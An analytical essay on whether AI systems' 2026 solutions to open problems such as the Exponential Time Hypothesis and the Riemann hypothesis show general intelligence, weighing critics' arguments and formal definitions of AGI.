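ARC Prize wants its next test to require new ideas. Open problems in mathematics already do, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve the most famous ones. The best argument that this shows general ability is that the solutions could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. First Proof's unpublished problems offered similar protection against memorized answers, but the mathematicians who wrote them had already proved them in a few pages. By contrast, the best specialists had failed to solve the famous open problems, often for decades, so a model can't solve one by lightly adapting a published answer.

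But companies choose which successes to announce. If a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems and the model solves 20 that happen to suit it, readers who hear only about those 20 will greatly overestimate its chance of solving the next one. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks it was reasonable to suspect this kind of selection in earlier results but not in the Riemann hypothesis. For decades, people had named that problem as the one whose solution would be a warning sign.

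### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", each with at most three variables. The task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Before 2026, the best algorithms with proven guarantees took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39*n*).

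The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that researchers might lower the 0.39 but could never bring it down to zero. In other words, there is some fixed number *δ* > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. To refute the hypothesis, someone has to find an algorithm that takes

*2^o(n) steps*

where *o(n)* is any quantity that grows more slowly than *n*. For example, an exponent of *n*/log₂ *n* would be enough. With 1,024 variables that exponent is about 102, compared with about 400 for the older algorithms, and the advantage keeps growing with *n*. (The example only illustrates the notation.)

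On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found. It included a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. But people had supplied the exact question more than twenty years earlier. Whether P equals NP remains open, because that question concerns algorithms whose number of steps grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and 2^o(n) can be far larger.

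This is unusually good evidence against imitation, because the literature favored the wrong answer. Many published results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version, and both are now disproved. A model that only reproduced the opinions in its training text would have treated the hypothesis as a safe assumption.

It is harder to say how new the ideas were. Systems at two companies found refutations in the same month, and people then quickly simplified the proof, which suggests that known techniques were nearly enough. But every complexity theorist had access to the same techniques, and none had found the algorithm.

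### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers occur. A zero with real part *β* would make the count of primes up to *x* stray from its smooth estimate by roughly *x^β*. At *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, a zero with real part 0.6 would allow deviations of around 10⁶⁰, whereas zeros on the line at ½ allow only about 10⁵⁰.

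On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an internal Claude model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers he ran accepted this version too.

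*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that certain combinations of sums over the primes stay below *x^(½ + ε)*, for any positive *ε*, throughout long ranges of *x*. The next step shows that this bound rules out zeros with real part above ½. The last step uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every nontrivial zero at real part *β* with another at 1 − *β*. A nontrivial zero with real part below ½ would need a partner above ½, so all nontrivial zeros must have real part ½.

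The hard estimate descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. To limit the number of points *N* on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero *m* times over at every point. If the function can have at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions, then

*N ≤ D / m*

If *D* = 1,000 and *m* = 10, for instance, the curve has at most 100 points. The method works well only when *m* is large. A function has a repeated zero where its derivatives are zero too, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear what could replace *m* in the original problem.

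In the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift is a standard procedure for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each link imitates some of the multiplicity in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested that, for a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain should be about √*X* links long. If *X* is a trillion, the chain has about a million theta lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

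Most of the remaining material is known mathematics, and there is an enormous amount of it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on a first look that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetric functions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a similar remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

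The proof looks like a new combination of known tools, linked by at least one idea that surprised an expert. Only two days after the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is still impossible to tell whether it did, because the proof is so long and rough. Marcus also called the result "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since said that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages, and Sernau's much shorter version suggests that most of them were unnecessary.

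### How much depended on Alpöge

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. OpenAI had released hundreds of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months, though his timeline for the proof itself runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

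Alpöge says he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then found the right place to try the combination on the real problem. After that, Claude was far ahead of him. Much of the later argument uses a kind of symmetric function that Alpöge says he has not mastered, so he could hardly have dictated it.

Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone, and argues that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. The first claim fits Anthropic's report that Claude failed in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, though it produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product. But the November model may have been stronger. A fair test would be to give the November model the same computing power and the October results, without Alpöge's suggestions, and see how far it got.

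Marcus's second claim is less convincing. Working with an expert doesn't show that a system lacks general ability, since human mathematicians also collaborate on problems that none of them could solve alone. According to Anthropic, the core of the 3-SAT algorithm needed no guidance. Alpöge's role does make the proof evidence of a team's ability, so Claude shouldn't get credit for every good decision in it.

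### Knowledge and exact checking

The best argument against reading these results as general ability applies even if the proofs are original. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models succeed in fields where the underlying model already has enough knowledge and a program can check answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field. Its literature goes back centuries and much of it is online, and a Lean checker can accept or reject a proof without human judgment.

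The following invented numbers show how much difference a checker makes. Suppose a model has only a 0.1% chance of producing a correct solution on each independent attempt. If a program recognizes correct solutions perfectly, then 5,000 attempts will produce at least one with a probability of

*1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%*

Now put the same model in a field where solutions go to a human reviewer, who accepts every good one but also 1% of the bad ones. On average, 5,000 attempts will yield 5 good solutions and about 50 bad ones that the reviewer accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are good is then

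*5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 9%*

The model would look brilliant in the first field and unreliable in the second, even though it would be equally good at both. Exact checking gives a similar advantage in reinforcement learning.

Marcus argues more specifically that Alpöge and Claude's proof relied on tools that have no counterpart in biology or business. They used Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people wrote over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing achievement that hardly carried over to anything else.

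The part about Lean and Mathlib is right, but the comparison with Deep Blue goes too far. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, translate and hold conversations. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help to prove the theorem, and there are infinitely many true but useless lemmas. Someone or something still had to pick a promising direction, such as the chain of √*X* theta lifts. That kind of judgement may be an ability that works in other fields.

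Solving an open problem can rule out memorization without showing that a model reasons well in general. Suppose a tester starts with equal belief in three explanations of a model's earlier successes: it memorizes answers, it reasons well only in verifiable domains, or it reasons well in general. A model that only memorizes answers has no chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. If the other two explanations make a proof equally likely, then by Bayes' rule a proof raises the tester's belief in each from a third to a half and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Proving more theorems wouldn't change those odds either, so telling the two explanations apart requires evidence from a different kind of work.

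### Whether models can form new hypotheses

In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Zahavy argued that language models can deduce consequences from premises but can't leap from evidence to a new hypothesis. This is no longer true of all hypotheses, because GPT-5.5 worked out every hidden law of ARIA's invented chemistry world by experiment. The proofs are also evidence against the general claim, though less direct. Mathematicians searching for a proof constantly guess which intermediate statements might be true and useful, and the length of the chain was such a guess until the rest of the argument confirmed it.

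A narrower version of Zahavy's claim still holds. People had already written exact statements of both open problems, and these defined what would count as success. Without such a statement, Einstein had to decide which facts about gravity a new theory should explain and what kind of theory it should be. The nearest equivalent in mathematics would be a new concept or question that other mathematicians adopt because it organizes their subject. The Einstein Test addresses this narrower claim directly, but existing vintage models are too weak for a failure to be informative.

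### Work that is slow or hard to check

If the ability behind the proofs were fully general, models should also do well on tasks where checking takes time or depends on judgement. For most of 2026, they did much worse on such tasks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Two months later, the best model on the Remote Labor Index still failed most of the benchmark's freelance projects, where people judge whether a client would accept the finished work. The comparison is loose because the models came from different companies. Freelance work also involves tools, large files and visual details, any of which could cause a failure however well the model reasons. The best score had also risen about sixfold in nine months, so models were improving at judged work too, though from a much lower level.

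*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to isolating judgement. It tests how well a model chooses experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent programs and runs them for every model, so a model can't score higher by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Those best attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to get the same result.

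The efficiency of models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Ten months of such growth is a factor of

*2^(10/3) ≈ 10*

so the trend implies that the best model of December 2025 had less than a quarter of the best experts' efficiency. A change that large in under a year is hard to reconcile with the view that models can search but have no sense of what is worth trying.

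TasteVal tests AI research, which is still similar to mathematics. Experiments take time and money, so checking an idea is slower than in Lean, but they usually produce a number that shows whether the idea worked. Models have also trained on a huge literature about machine learning. The knowledge condition therefore holds completely and the checking condition holds in part. A similar test in history or management would be more informative, because experts there often disagree about whether a conclusion was right even with all the evidence.

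Another way to separate the two explanations is to train a model only on mathematics and measure what happens to its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, scientific questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics showed little of that gain elsewhere. The group then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written solutions. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general abilities.

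This suggests that the training method matters as well as the subject. Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so their models may gain more outside mathematics than the first comparison implies. But Qwen3-14B is tiny by 2026 standards, and most of the other tests also had answers that were easy to check. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skill carries over between fields with easily checked answers than that it carries over to giving good advice.

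Even within mathematics, some of the work is hard to check. For most mathematicians, the point of a proof is to understand why a theorem is true, and a program can't certify an explanation. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the blow-up result for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying written proof, so a successful check of the Lean proof would not verify the written one.

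The Riemann proof came as Lean code, with no written proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument read "like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to begin a readable guide. Its second draft, finished two days after the announcement, ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements without proving any of them outright. A draft produced so quickly is weak evidence of how well AI will eventually explain the proof. It does show that a proof can be found without a readable explanation, which rarely happened when people had to do both. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that the work on the hypothesis can now begin.

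### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's dissent

On November 13, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) says Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

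The first forecast requires only a small inference from the evidence. Much of AI research has measurable results, and TasteVal suggests that models are already good at choosing experiments. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. The forecast about every field requires more, because either the ability has to carry over to work that nobody can score exactly, or AI systems that do AI research have to invent training methods that don't depend on exact scores. In the second case, even an ability confined to verifiable domains could lead to a general system, though the proofs don't indicate how long that would take.

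Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The debate took place a week after the Riemann proof, so Erdil had not overlooked it. The two conditions in *ARC-AGI-3* give one reason why someone could accept the proof and still expect full automation to come late. A model can try thousands of lemmas in an afternoon, but a company may have to wait a year to learn whether its new manager was a good choice, and will then have the result of only one attempt.

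Past forecasts are a reason not to put much weight on either date. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. These forecasts all underestimated AI. But they concerned mathematics, where both conditions hold, so they don't show that forecasts about management or medicine are wrong by as much.

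## Whether the line between narrow and general can be drawn

Patel and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to do every job, but both assume that being good at mathematics is different from being good at everything. Other researchers reject that distinction, either because they think language models are already general or because they think nothing is, including people. A practical objection is that if developers can train a system for every useful task, nobody may need a general one.

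### Judging machines by their behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the best language models were already generally intelligent. They used a common definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which requires both breadth and depth. They admitted that there is no exact threshold but thought that clear cases were enough. People are generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator isn't, however well it multiplies.

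Chen and colleagues mainly argue that we should judge whether machines understand something as we judge other people, by their conversation and problem-solving, without needing to look inside their heads. According to Erika Johnson, who summarized the essay for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 experiment took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two. The case for the third is much stronger than when they wrote, because in November Claude helped Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

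Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in Noema in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower than its successors but already general-purpose. On this view, a system can be general long before it is reliable.

Language models have solved mathematicians' unpublished problems and discovered the rules of an invented chemistry. These results contradict the common objection that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. A milder objection is that models need vastly more examples than a child does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an essay's reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one.

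Two chess masters with identical ratings are equally good at chess, even if one needed only a year to reach that level and the other took longer. But if a club wants one of them to learn shogi, or Japanese chess, by next spring, the one who needed only a year is clearly the better choice. Their ratings don't show this difference, and a list of the things a system can already do, however long, doesn't show how quickly it could learn something new.

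In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to defining intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to everything anyone might type, would pass any written test, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible messages of only 20 fragments is

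*50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴*

and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this beside the point, because the example only has to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It does show that. But the size matters for anyone who suspects that real models work like the table. A model with ten trillion parameters has room for only a minute share of 10⁹⁴ replies, so it has to work out most of its answers from something more general than a stored list.

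Maudlin's other argument is better. Shoppers can recognize real fruit at a glance, but would have to look more carefully if they knew the shop also sold imitations. Likewise, people can infer understanding from another person's good answers because they know roughly how people come to give them. They lack that knowledge about a machine, especially one trained to produce humanlike text.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give an example of a difference that similar answers can hide. In a study of news sources, models and people often agreed on which sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also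 object that the *Nature* essay replaces the original idea of AGI, flexibility in new situations, with success on benchmarks for which developers train their models. They dismissed AI's solutions to open problems as the result of fast searches through known techniques, but they wrote before the autumn's proofs, which are much harder to dismiss in this way.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to infer thought from signs of thought, because engineers optimize a model to produce those signs and other people then cite them as evidence. This is a good objection to the Turing test, which relies on a judge's impression, but a poor one to results that don't rely on one. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

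Some critics argue from how the models work. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a model works by predicting the next word fragment, and in Vannacci's view this explains its behaviour without invoking intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares models to stage magicians, whose methods guarantee that the magic isn't real, however convincing the trick.

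But a model predicts the next fragment whether it gets a sum right or wrong, so saying that it does so doesn't explain the right answer. To explain that, a researcher would have to find the procedure inside the model, which might be ordinary addition. Feser's argument concerns real understanding and would still apply if a machine could do everything that people do, so it can't help anyone tell a narrow machine from a general one.

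The definition also has a more practical weakness. Daniel Story, another contributor at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it bias towards humans when critics bring up tasks that involve movement. Chen and colleagues argue that being unable to move did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. That seems right, but it leaves open which human tasks should count towards general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, so the answer to the essay's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

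### Humans as specialists

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is not especially hard, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

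Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A rough calculation shows how tiny. Consider every possible rule that gives a yes or no answer to 60 yes-or-no inputs. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations of inputs, or about 10¹⁸, and a rule can give either answer to each, so the number of rules is about 2^(10¹⁸). A brain or computer with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* different states, so it can learn at most 2^*b* different rules. With a million billion bits, that is a share of roughly

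*2^(10¹⁵) / 2^(10¹⁸) ≈ 2^(−10¹⁸)*

So no human is general in this sense, and neither is any machine that anyone could build. This measure puts Carlsen and Stockfish equally close to zero, which makes it useless for distinguishing a chess program from a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suggest a better way to treat the problem. They agree that there is no single correct scale of general intelligence, because any scale depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks and weights. Yet they also think that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. These two views are compatible. Suppose that Stockfish scores 100% at chess and nothing at anything else, while a person scores 30% at chess and 70% at everything else. If chess has a weight of *w* in the total, Stockfish gets the higher score only when

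*w > 0.3w + 0.7(1 − w)*

which means that *w* must be more than 0.5. Someone would have to count chess as over half of everything worth doing. By contrast, a comparison between a current language model and a person can easily change with the weights, because each is far ahead of the other at many things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven pattern "strange intelligence" and expect it to last. They conclude that neither an obvious blunder nor a high IQ test score shows by itself whether a system has general intelligence.

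Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view, but they object to the word "general" and to using human performance as the standard.

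Measuring how fast a system learns has an advantage over listing what it can do, because a system that had merely trained for ten jobs would have no head start on the eleventh. But testers would still have to decide which new skills to time. Suppose one system learns each of nine programming jobs in a day but takes 1,000 days to learn nursing, while another learns each of the ten jobs in 30 days. The first system has a much better median (one day against 30) but a much worse average (about 101 days against 30). Which system is more adaptable depends on how much nursing counts. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the range of learnable tasks as well as the speed, and they limit that range to tasks with "utility", which they deliberately leave undefined. A wide range of tasks is what most people mean by generality, so the new goal still depends on generality, the idea it was supposed to replace.

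The team also predicts that specialized systems will outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources will be worse at folding proteins if it also has to fold laundry. That prediction looks weaker after an autumn when the same general-purpose models set records in mathematics, programming and ARC Prize's games. The team accepts that a model can specialize internally by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. But this makes the prediction hard to refute, since any successful general model might be doing that.

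### Near and far from the training data

People who agree on which tasks matter can still disagree about which are out-of-distribution. Under one common geometric definition, each example is a list of numbers, and a new example is an interpolation if it lies between the training examples and an extrapolation if it lies outside them. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion of the *Nature* essay, points out that when the lists are very long, almost every new example is an extrapolation.

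To see why, imagine 1,000 training examples, each consisting of *d* independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new example is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, and it is out of range only if it ranks first or last. To lie between the training examples it has to be within range on all *d* measurements, which happens with a probability of at most

*(999/1001)^d*

If a new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each measurement, and the measurements are independent, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 98% for 10 measurements. For 10,000, the number of pixels in a very small photograph, it is about two in a billion. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so that figure is only illustrative. But an image classifier can recognize a new cat in a photograph that falls outside the range, so whether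 an example counts as extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Other descriptions of the training distribution make almost every task familiar. If a language model's training distribution includes every text people have written, and anything someone could make by combining them, it is hard to say what lies outside it. A sonnet about Danish sales tax combines two familiar things. On a generous description, general relativity did too, since physicists already had the geometry of curved spaces. Attributing every failure to an unfamiliar task and every success to a familiar one explains nothing if we are free to choose the description after seeing the results.

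Testers can avoid this by predicting beforehand which changes will make a task unfamiliar, as researchers did with sums in base 9. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a blog post from 2024, shows that such predictions can be wrong. Language models of the time were bad at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and they failed almost completely when researchers disguised the same problems with different words. The author thought the models might therefore be unable to reason in new situations, although some disguises, such as one object "feasting" another, were so strange that people would have struggled too. Within months, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and the author moved towards the view that language models can reason generally.

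The same post suggests using people as a reference point. Noughts and crosses in seven dimensions has simple rules, but hardly anyone can play it in their head without a lot of practice. Under this proposal, a machine should have to handle tasks that are in-distribution for humans, but failing at tasks that aren't shouldn't count against it. This makes the standard clearer, but also more dependent on human peculiarities.

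Researchers can sometimes avoid measuring distance by finding out how a model produces its answers. The contributor at Leiter Reports mentions induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Zorbin Quell" once, they help the model complete "Zorbin" with "Quell" the next time, even if neither name was in the training data. A researcher who understands this rule can say where it will work and fail without deciding whether Zorbin Quell is in-distribution.

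### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mathematicians have an exact version of the claim that no learner is general. David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no-free-lunch" theorems for search problems in 1997. Let *X* be a finite set of possible solutions and *Y* a finite set of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every solution a score. A search method tries one solution at a time, never repeats one, and can use the scores so far to choose the next. If *s* is a particular list of the first *m* scores, then for any two methods *A* and *B*

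*Σ Pr(s | f, m, A) = Σ Pr(s | f, m, B)*

where each sum runs over every possible function *f* from *X* to *Y*. If all of these functions count equally, no method finds good solutions faster on average than any other, including blind guessing.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses the corresponding result for learning. If every function from inputs to answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs that were not in the training data. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations. If the training data give the right answers for six of these, and all six fit the rule "the answer is yes if the first input is yes", the remaining two can have four different pairs of answers, all equally likely. Any pair of guesses will be entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so a learner that follows the rule and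 one that does the opposite will both average 50% on these two combinations.

The result depends on giving equal weight to every function, and almost all functions have no pattern. For 20 yes-or-no inputs, a complete table of answers has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. There are fewer than 2^1,001 computer programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the share of functions that such a short program can calculate is less than

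*2^1,001 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^(−1,047,575)*

The problems people face have patterns, unlike problems drawn at random in this way. Objects stay where people put them, and tomorrow's grammar will be much like today's. A learner that expects patterns does better than chance on such problems and correspondingly worse on patternless ones, which almost nobody wants solved. The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but they don't limit how many kinds of patterned problem one learner can master.

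Majumdar accepts that learning becomes a well-defined problem once someone specifies a structured range of tasks, but says it can then no longer be called universal. This is correct, and it matters for definitions of intelligence that cover every computable environment, but most definitions of AGI were never meant to be universal. Morris and colleagues, for example, limit theirs to most of the cognitive tasks that people do.

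### AGI relative to a distribution

Majumdar also offers a definition of AGI that includes the choice of tasks. An agent is never AGI as such, but only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution *μ* over them, a method of scoring and a budget of resources such as computing time. Nine conditions apply, and the one for breadth is

*Pr( score on a task from μ ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ*

Here *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of failures the definition allows. People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely specify any of these, and their claims would be easier to check if they did.

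According to one theorem, the same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, each containing a single task, and the agent does one task well and the other badly. By the same argument, no person is generally intelligent, since anyone would fail if the only task were echolocation. So the theorem shows that a claim of generality must specify a distribution, but it doesn't show that all distributions are equally reasonable.

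Another theorem seems more threatening, because Majumdar concludes from it that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can end an agent's status as AGI. The proof replaces a share *η* of the tasks with one that the agent fails. If its failure rate was *f* before, it becomes

*(1 − η) · f + η*

An agent that fails 1% of tasks qualifies under a definition that tolerates 5%. Changing 2% of the tasks raises its failure rate to just under 3%, so it still qualifies. Disqualifying it would take a change of about 4%. The theorem as stated covers only changes larger than *δ*, so "arbitrarily small" is an overstatement. An agent only just inside the limit could lose its status after a tiny change, but a student who passed by one mark could also have failed a slightly different exam.

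Majumdar also argues that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI, and that an AI system therefore can't reliably certify itself or its successors. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. For agents with a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a tester could run every task. And developers need only good evidence about the agent they have built, not a method that is right about every conceivable agent.

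The most useful part of the definition may be its condition on transfer. Experience with some tasks must raise the agent's average score on fresh tasks from the same distribution, compared with an identical agent that lacks the experience. Majumdar includes this condition to exclude a "bag of independent skills", for which practice in law would not improve performance in medicine. Testers would have to make sure that the fresh tasks differ from the ones the agent has practised. If the distribution contained only 50 tasks, even a bag of skills would improve by learning them one at a time.

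### Covering every useful task

A developer could accept all this and still not care, because customers pay for finished work, and a bag of skills that contains everything they want is as good to them as general intelligence. Another contributor at Leiter Reports believes that language models can only interpolate, but that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation, so the limitation rarely matters. AI companies also employ many people to find what their models can't do yet and add it to the training.

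This argument is good for large, stable occupations but weaker for small ones, because someone has to pay for the coverage. Suppose it costs $2 million to collect examples, build tests and train a model for a new occupation, and the model saves employers $20,000 a year per worker. With 10,000 workers, the investment pays for itself in four days. With 50 workers it takes two years, so the investment would never pay for itself if the work changed so much that the developer had to start again every year. Cheaper training would make more occupations worth covering, but not all of them.

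New tasks also keep appearing. If 100 appear every year and developers need six months to cover each, then even with enough staff to work on all of them at once, about

*100 × ½ = 50*

are without coverage at any given time. That could be a very small share of all tasks. But they would always be the newest ones, such as the response to a new disease, where an employer is least likely to find an experienced human instead.

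### A job that changes every three months

The delay matters most when a job changes faster than developers can retrain a model. Suppose a company revises a job every three months, and a developer starts training on each version the day it takes effect but needs six months to finish.

| Months | Current version of the job | Newest trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1 | none |
| 3–6 | 2 | none |
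| 6–9 | 3 | version 1 |
| 9–12 | 4 | version 2 |

The model is always two versions behind. The developer is already training two models at once, and adding more wouldn't help, since each would still arrive six months late. In general, if a job changes every *C* months and learning a new version takes *L* months, a worker is up to date for a share of the time equal to

*max(0, 1 − L/C)*

The retrained model is never up to date, while an employee who learns each version within two weeks is up to date for 11 of every 13 weeks, or 85% of the time. If the job changed only every two years, the model would be up to date 75% of the time, and its speed and low cost might well make up for the time it was out of date.

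An outdated model can still be useful. If each revision alters a random tenth of the job, a model two versions behind has the right training for 0.9², or 81%, of it. Developers who know roughly what changes to expect can also prepare for them. For example, they could train a tax model on thousands of invented tax codes so that it learns to apply a new code instead of memorizing the current one.

Often the model needs no retraining, because language models can learn from instructions and examples in their input. The company could therefore give the model the new manual on the day it comes out. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's games while playing them, with the help of its own notes. The six-month delay may therefore disappear for changes that someone has written down clearly.

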